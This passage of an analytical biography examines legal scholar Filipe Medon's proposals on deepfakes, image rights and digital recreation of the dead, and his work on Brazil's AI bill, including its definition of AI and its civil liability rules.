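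A photograph that identifies someone is also personal data under the LGPD, which gives living people a second route to protection. Medon cited the data protection authority's preliminary findings against Meta, which included an inadequate legal basis for using people's data and a lack of safeguards for children. The LGPD probably doesn't protect the dead, since, as Castro notes, it refers to natural persons and does not provide for the deceased.

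His first clause would ban commercial use of images, audio or video of identifiable people without their authorisation, even for training, subject to exceptions in other laws. It would also ban indiscriminate collection from the internet, especially to build databases for recognising faces or inferring emotions. In practice, a developer cannot easily get permission from everyone who appears in millions of photographs, so the rule's effect would depend on the exceptions in those other laws.

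The same clause would prohibit contracts that allow artificial recreation for an indefinite time and unspecified purposes. This would meet a demand from voice actors and address the doubt in the 2021 article about consenting to a result one cannot see. Medon cited a São Paulo case in which an announcer said an advertisement had used his voice, while the defendant said AI had generated the voice. The appeal court set aside the ruling against the announcer and ordered expert evidence.

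The bill already required AI systems to put an identifier in all "synthetic content", meaning content that AI had generated or significantly modified. Medon wanted it to define deepfakes separately, with a definition taken from the European Union's AI Act, and to require whoever deploys the system to disclose them clearly, even for private, non-commercial uses. Under his proposal, artistic and satirical works could carry a less intrusive notice, and platforms would have to detect and label AI content where possible. This distinction between synthetic content and deepfakes was still in dispute in August 2026, when André Mendonça, a judge of the Superior Electoral Court, proposed that the court separate the two in its decisions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Mendonça propõe tese do TSE para julgar deepfakes* (2026).

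The clause on the dead makes two of the article's criteria mandatory. Anyone recreating a dead person would need prior, express authorisation for specific purposes, given by the person in life or, failing that, by the relatives listed in article 12. The recreation would also have to respect the person's social character. Subject to the heirs' rights, public prosecutors could sue over flagrant violations, which would help where there is no family or the family approved the abuse.

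Unlike the article, the 2024 text does not expressly say what happens if the person refused. Gonçalves and Xavier report that Madonna changed her will to forbid AI recreations of her after her death. Under the 2021 criteria, that would stop her heirs from agreeing to one, but under the 2024 text they could argue that, because she had given no authorisation, the decision passed to them.

None of these four proposals entered the Senate's version in the form Medon suggested. The bill the Senate passed six days later included the identifier for synthetic content and a short rule that AI systems must respect personality rights when using people's images and voices, but both were already in the text he was commenting on. His training clause opens in nearly the same words as the rule, so he was probably trying to expand it. After the Volkswagen advertisement, other lawmakers had introduced separate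 bills on recreating the dead. Khauaja (2024), in *El dilema ético de la necromancia digital*, called this response a partial solution.

### Other articles and chapters

Medon, Marco Aurélio Marrafon and Ilton Norberto Robl Filho wrote an article on disinformation that was in press in early 2021. In the passage Medon quotes from it, they argue that freedom of expression does not protect deepfakes made to deceive or coordinated networks of inauthentic accounts, because such content does not express anyone's personality and damages the exchange of ideas on which democracy depends. This position is stronger than the one in his slides, where he presents labelling as a technical safeguard that does not limit speech.

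Medon's *(Over)sharenting* (2022), also published in RBDCivil, uses actual cases to examine how parents and others overexpose children's images and personal data online. Consent is especially awkward here because the parents who would normally protect a child's image may be the people publishing it. The author's note still describes him as a doctoral student, so he finished his doctorate in 2022 or later.

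His chapters in edited books focus more on liability and data. Besides the chapter with Teffé on company directors, he wrote one on automated decisions for a 2020 collection edited by Tepedino and Silva. In it, he argues that lawyers need to consider AI and data protection together to safeguard fundamental rights.

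## Work on Brazil's AI bill

Medon began working on legislation in 2022, when the Senate appointed him to the Commission of Jurists. The Commission proposed special liability rules for AI. Two years later, Medon praised a version of the bill that no longer included them.

### The Commission of Jurists

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the Commission on 17 February 2022 to draft a replacement for three AI bills. The most debated of them, Bill 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber of Deputies and made fault-based liability the main rule. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, who wrote that bill, attended the Commission's opening meeting on 30 March. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he said he had deliberately written a law of principles and had not tried to foresee everything about AI.

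The Commission had 18 members, including its chair, the Superior Court of Justice judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, and its rapporteur, the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, who was responsible for putting the text together. Medon's deepfakes article had cited Cueva's worries about detection algorithms. The Commission had 120 days to finish, and in July the Senate gave it another 120.

The Commission held four days of public hearings in April and May and an international seminar in June, and it received 102 written submissions. Five subgroups then drafted chapters on different subjects. The members approved the result unanimously on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and delivered it five days later. Most of these figures come from the minutes of the final meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). At that meeting, one member put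 the report at more than 900 pages. The draft law had just over 40 articles.

Mendes explained the draft before the vote, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022). The draft gave everyone affected by an AI system certain rights, including the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human involvement. These rights applied whatever the system's level of risk, while companies' duties increased with risk. The draft banned a few uses, such as government scoring of people by their social behaviour. It classed others as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and self-driving cars that could endanger people. High-risk systems required testing, documentation and measures against bias.

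### Medon's part in it

Medon was the last member to speak at the opening meeting. He repeated Balkin's point about the humans behind robots, which also appears in his dissertation. He said the law should not let those humans escape responsibility, but that careless liability rules could hold back technology and the economy. He considered full compensation for victims the most important aim of liability, but thought preventing harm mattered more than liability itself.

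He also opposed choosing a single liability regime in advance, whether strict or fault-based, because there is more than one kind of AI. He warned against a law that repeated principles from international documents without adding concrete measures against problems such as algorithmic discrimination.

The final draft contained concrete measures of this kind, but Medon does not deserve sole credit for them. At the same meeting, Clara Iglesias Keller, another member, had also asked for anti-discrimination measures that went beyond principles. By May, Mendes was reporting broad agreement among the outside experts that principles were not enough.

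His most visible job was moderating the hearing on civil liability on 13 May with Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar who had helped to write the LGPD. The session was due to last 75 minutes, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 13/05/2022* (2022). Senado Federal's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists four speakers: Schreiber, Medon's former supervisor; Mulholland, one of his examiners; Nelson Rosenvald of the Brazilian Institute for Studies on Civil Liability; and Gisela Sampaio of the law firm BMA. All the members could suggest speakers for the hearings, so Medon may not have chosen Schreiber and Mulholland himself.

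Medon also worked in a subgroup with Doneda, who died between the vote on the draft and its delivery. The minutes list Doneda among the five subgroup coordinators but do not show which subject each one coordinated. Doneda is first in the list of coordinators and "concepts, foundations and principles" is first in the list of subjects, but this is only weak evidence that it was their subject.

No passage of the draft is credited to Medon in the minutes, and he did not claim one in his speeches. Mendes called the report a collective work. When she thanked members who had been especially active in the discussions and the drafting, she named the five coordinators and seven others, but not Medon. Lists of thanks are often incomplete, so the omission is not good evidence that he did little, but it is a reason not to describe him as an author of any particular rule.

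After the vote, he said the text gave real effect to rights and put people first. He said the Commission had tried to regulate the technology's interactions with people and to avoid "shields of immunity", but he did not discuss the liability rules in detail. He also described the draft as unfinished work for Congress and society to continue.

### From draft to pending bill

Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, and a temporary Senate committee revised it with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. In late 2024, lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), along with resistance from the right, stopped the committee from voting on his text, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. After the government and the opposition made a deal, Gomes cut some passages and the committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 December, the site reported.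 The full Senate passed it on 10 December.

A special committee on AI in the Chamber of Deputies held hearings in 2025, which the research and advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied. The government added a companion bill to create a national system for regulating AI. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until there was an agreement with the Senate, Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. An agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report then. The bill was still before the Chamber on 5 November 2026, when Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, wrote about its rules on paying rights holders.

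### The Chamber hearing of 4 December 2024

Medon spoke about the bill at the Chamber of Deputies the day before the Senate committee voted on it, so the deputies had not yet received the text. He urged Congress to pass the bill and to keep a single law for all sectors, based on both risks and rights. A law based only on risk sets out what companies must do before they release a system, while rights also let the people affected act afterwards, for example by demanding that the company explain or review its decision.

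Medon called the rights-based model a *jabuticaba*, after a Brazilian fruit whose name people use for anything found only in Brazil. The term is usually an insult, but he meant it as praise. He wanted the model to go further, especially by strengthening the right to review of automated decisions, where he said the LGPD already had a gap.

He had good reason to ask. The Commission's draft gave anyone affected by an AI system rights to explanation and human involvement, but the Senate's version limited the rights to explanation and human review to people affected by high-risk systems. Someone harmed by a decision from any other system would have to rely on the LGPD, which does not guarantee human review. A right to human review has some support in the Chamber. In June 2026, its science and technology committee approved a separate consumer rights bill that included one, according to TeleSíntese's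 *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

Medon also welcomed the bill's definition of AI, which followed that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from the information it receives how to generate results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Medon argued, in part, that because AI companies sell across borders, a shared definition makes trade easier and helps attract investment.

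One of the two corrections Medon wanted concerned the bill's reference to results that could influence a "virtual, physical or real" environment. He objected that virtual environments are real too, and quoted an OECD memorandum that had replaced "real" with "physical" for this reason. The Commission's draft, which he had approved, had made a similar mistake by contrasting "virtual" with "real".

His other proposed correction was to mention adaptiveness, the ability of some systems to keep changing after release. One of the OECD's examples is a voice recognition system that adjusts to its user's voice. The OECD says AI systems vary in adaptiveness, so mentioning it would not exclude systems that stay the same. It would draw attention to a problem for liability law, because a manufacturer may argue that a system was safe when sold and became dangerous only through use. The Senate passed the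 definition without either change.

The Senate's version had already improved the definition of AI by adding content to the list of outputs. The Commission's version listed predictions, recommendations and decisions. That left it unclear whether the law would cover programs that write text or generate images, the kind of system behind most of the deepfakes that concern Medon.

Medon's last general point was that Brazil should do more than legislate. He asked the government to update its national AI strategy and carry out its proposed AI plan, and he connected investment in AI with national sovereignty. The Commission had not covered investment. One of its members, Juliano Maranhão, said in December 2022 that investment, employment and environmental effects belonged in the national strategy and possibly in later laws.

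### Two versions of the liability rules

At the same hearing, Medon said it was important not to create a separate liability regime for AI, because Brazilian law already covered the issue satisfactorily. The Commission's draft had proposed such a regime. It would make suppliers and operators of high-risk or banned systems strictly liable, each according to its part in causing the harm. Suppliers and operators of all other systems would be presumed at fault unless they proved otherwise. Consumers would keep their rights under the Consumer Protection Code.

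The Senate's version also keeps the Consumer Protection Code for consumers but leaves other cases to the Civil Code and existing special laws. To decide which regime applies, a judge must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, who is involved, and whether the law already has a regime for them. The judge must also shift the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

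The difference matters for a job applicant who is rejected by a biased CV filter and is not the employer's consumer. The Commission's draft classed recruitment as high-risk, so she would not have to prove negligence by the employer or the software supplier. She would still have to show harm and causation, and might have to argue about each company's share of the blame. Under the Senate's version, she would first have to persuade a judge that strict liability applied, for example because using the filter was a risky activity under article 927 of the Civil Code. If she failed, she would have to rely on fault, perhaps with the burden of proof shifted in her favour.

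With a low-risk system, the Commission's draft would still have helped the victim by presuming fault. The Senate's version offers no automatic presumption.

In his slides, Medon did not mention the Commission's proposal or explain why he now opposed special rules after joining a unanimous vote for them. His opening speech in 2022 does not settle the question either, since he had rejected a single regime for every kind of AI, and the Commission's draft had two.

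Most likely, he accepted the Commission's rules as part of a compromise. In his dissertation, he had favoured applying existing law according to a system's type and autonomy. The Senate's version is closer to that view than the Commission's draft was, since it requires judges to consider autonomy and lets them choose between existing rules. If so, he returned in 2024 to a position he had held since 2019. But he may instead have changed his mind twice, and nothing he said at the Commission's public meetings rules that out.

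### Special rules or existing law

In Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mendes reviewed the hearings and said that the specialists who appeared before the Commission had firmly criticised Bill 21/2020 for making fault the main rule. They too disagreed about whether to replace it with a special regime or simply apply the law already in force.

She also mentioned a European Parliament model from 2020, which proposed strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for the rest. The Commission's draft has the same structure. The main argument for it is that a company can find out which rule will apply before it sells a system, and a victim does not have to spend years arguing about whether software is a risky activity. Presuming fault also helps people who cannot inspect the system that harmed them.

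The risk categories were written to help regulators decide which systems need close attention before release, but a system outside the high-risk list can still cause a serious injury. The victim would then have less protection than someone with a minor loss from a system on the list. Judges who apply the Civil Code can consider what happened in each case.

Rafael Montilla Polla, who holds a master's degree in law from the Federal University of Paraná, concludes in a 2025 article in *Revista Eletrônica do CEJUR* that civil law, interpreted for this new context, can deal with injuries caused by AI systems without new liability regimes or a new branch of law. He points out that an injury from a self-driving car may not be comparable to one from a voice assistant, because the systems do different things and involve different risks. Tepedino and Silva reached a similar conclusion in 2019, and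 Medon took a similar position in 2024.

Their approach depends heavily on the courts. One judge might treat a CV filter as a risky activity while another does not, and victims with similar claims would get different results until the Superior Court of Justice settled the point, which could take years. The Senate's rule on the burden of proof only reduces this problem, because a company that can prove it was careful may still avoid paying under a fault-based rule.

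European experience does not clearly support either side. The European Parliament's model never became law, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a narrower proposed directive on AI liability. But in 2024 the European Union revised its product liability directive to cover software expressly. The Brazilian debate continues. In 2026 Mulholland, who spoke on Medon's panel, published a critical analysis of the bill's liability rules, *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*.

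The case for special rules is stronger when the victim is not a consumer, because existing law is least certain there. Medon does not make this distinction when he says generally that the law already provides satisfactory answers.

### Rights and innovation

Industry objected mainly that the bill would make AI more expensive to develop and use in Brazil. The São Paulo business newspaper Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) also argued that the bill, which was meant to provide legal certainty, might create uncertainty if the Chamber left it unchanged. Bismarck's original bill instead set broad principles and few detailed duties, to give Brazilian companies and universities room to develop the technology.

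Medon replied that the law can both protect rights and encourage development if it is well calibrated. He cited Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University who argues that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. He compared regulation to a medicine that makes life possible in the right dose but kills in excess. He wanted a balance that always kept the human person at the centre.

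The comparison implies that too much regulation would be harmful, which is part of the objection. It also provides no way to tell how much regulation is right. Medon's slides contain no estimate, for example, of what the bill would cost a small company or how much harm it would prevent. His own proposals would have added more regulation, above all his clause on the commercial use of people's images.

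His support for the OECD definition is a better answer to business because it shows a specific way regulation can lower costs. A company that sells in several countries would not need to work out whether its product counted as AI under a different test in Brazil.

Other supporters of the bill thought it had already been weakened too much in places. Data Privacy Brasil backed Gomes's final text as an attempt to balance innovation and fundamental rights in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), published the day before Medon spoke. But the organisation regretted the loss of protections for workers and called the pressure from powerful industries extremely worrying.

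Medon discussed the bill again in his SKEMA lecture in September 2025, but the organisers' summary doesn't say whether he still opposed a separate liability regime.
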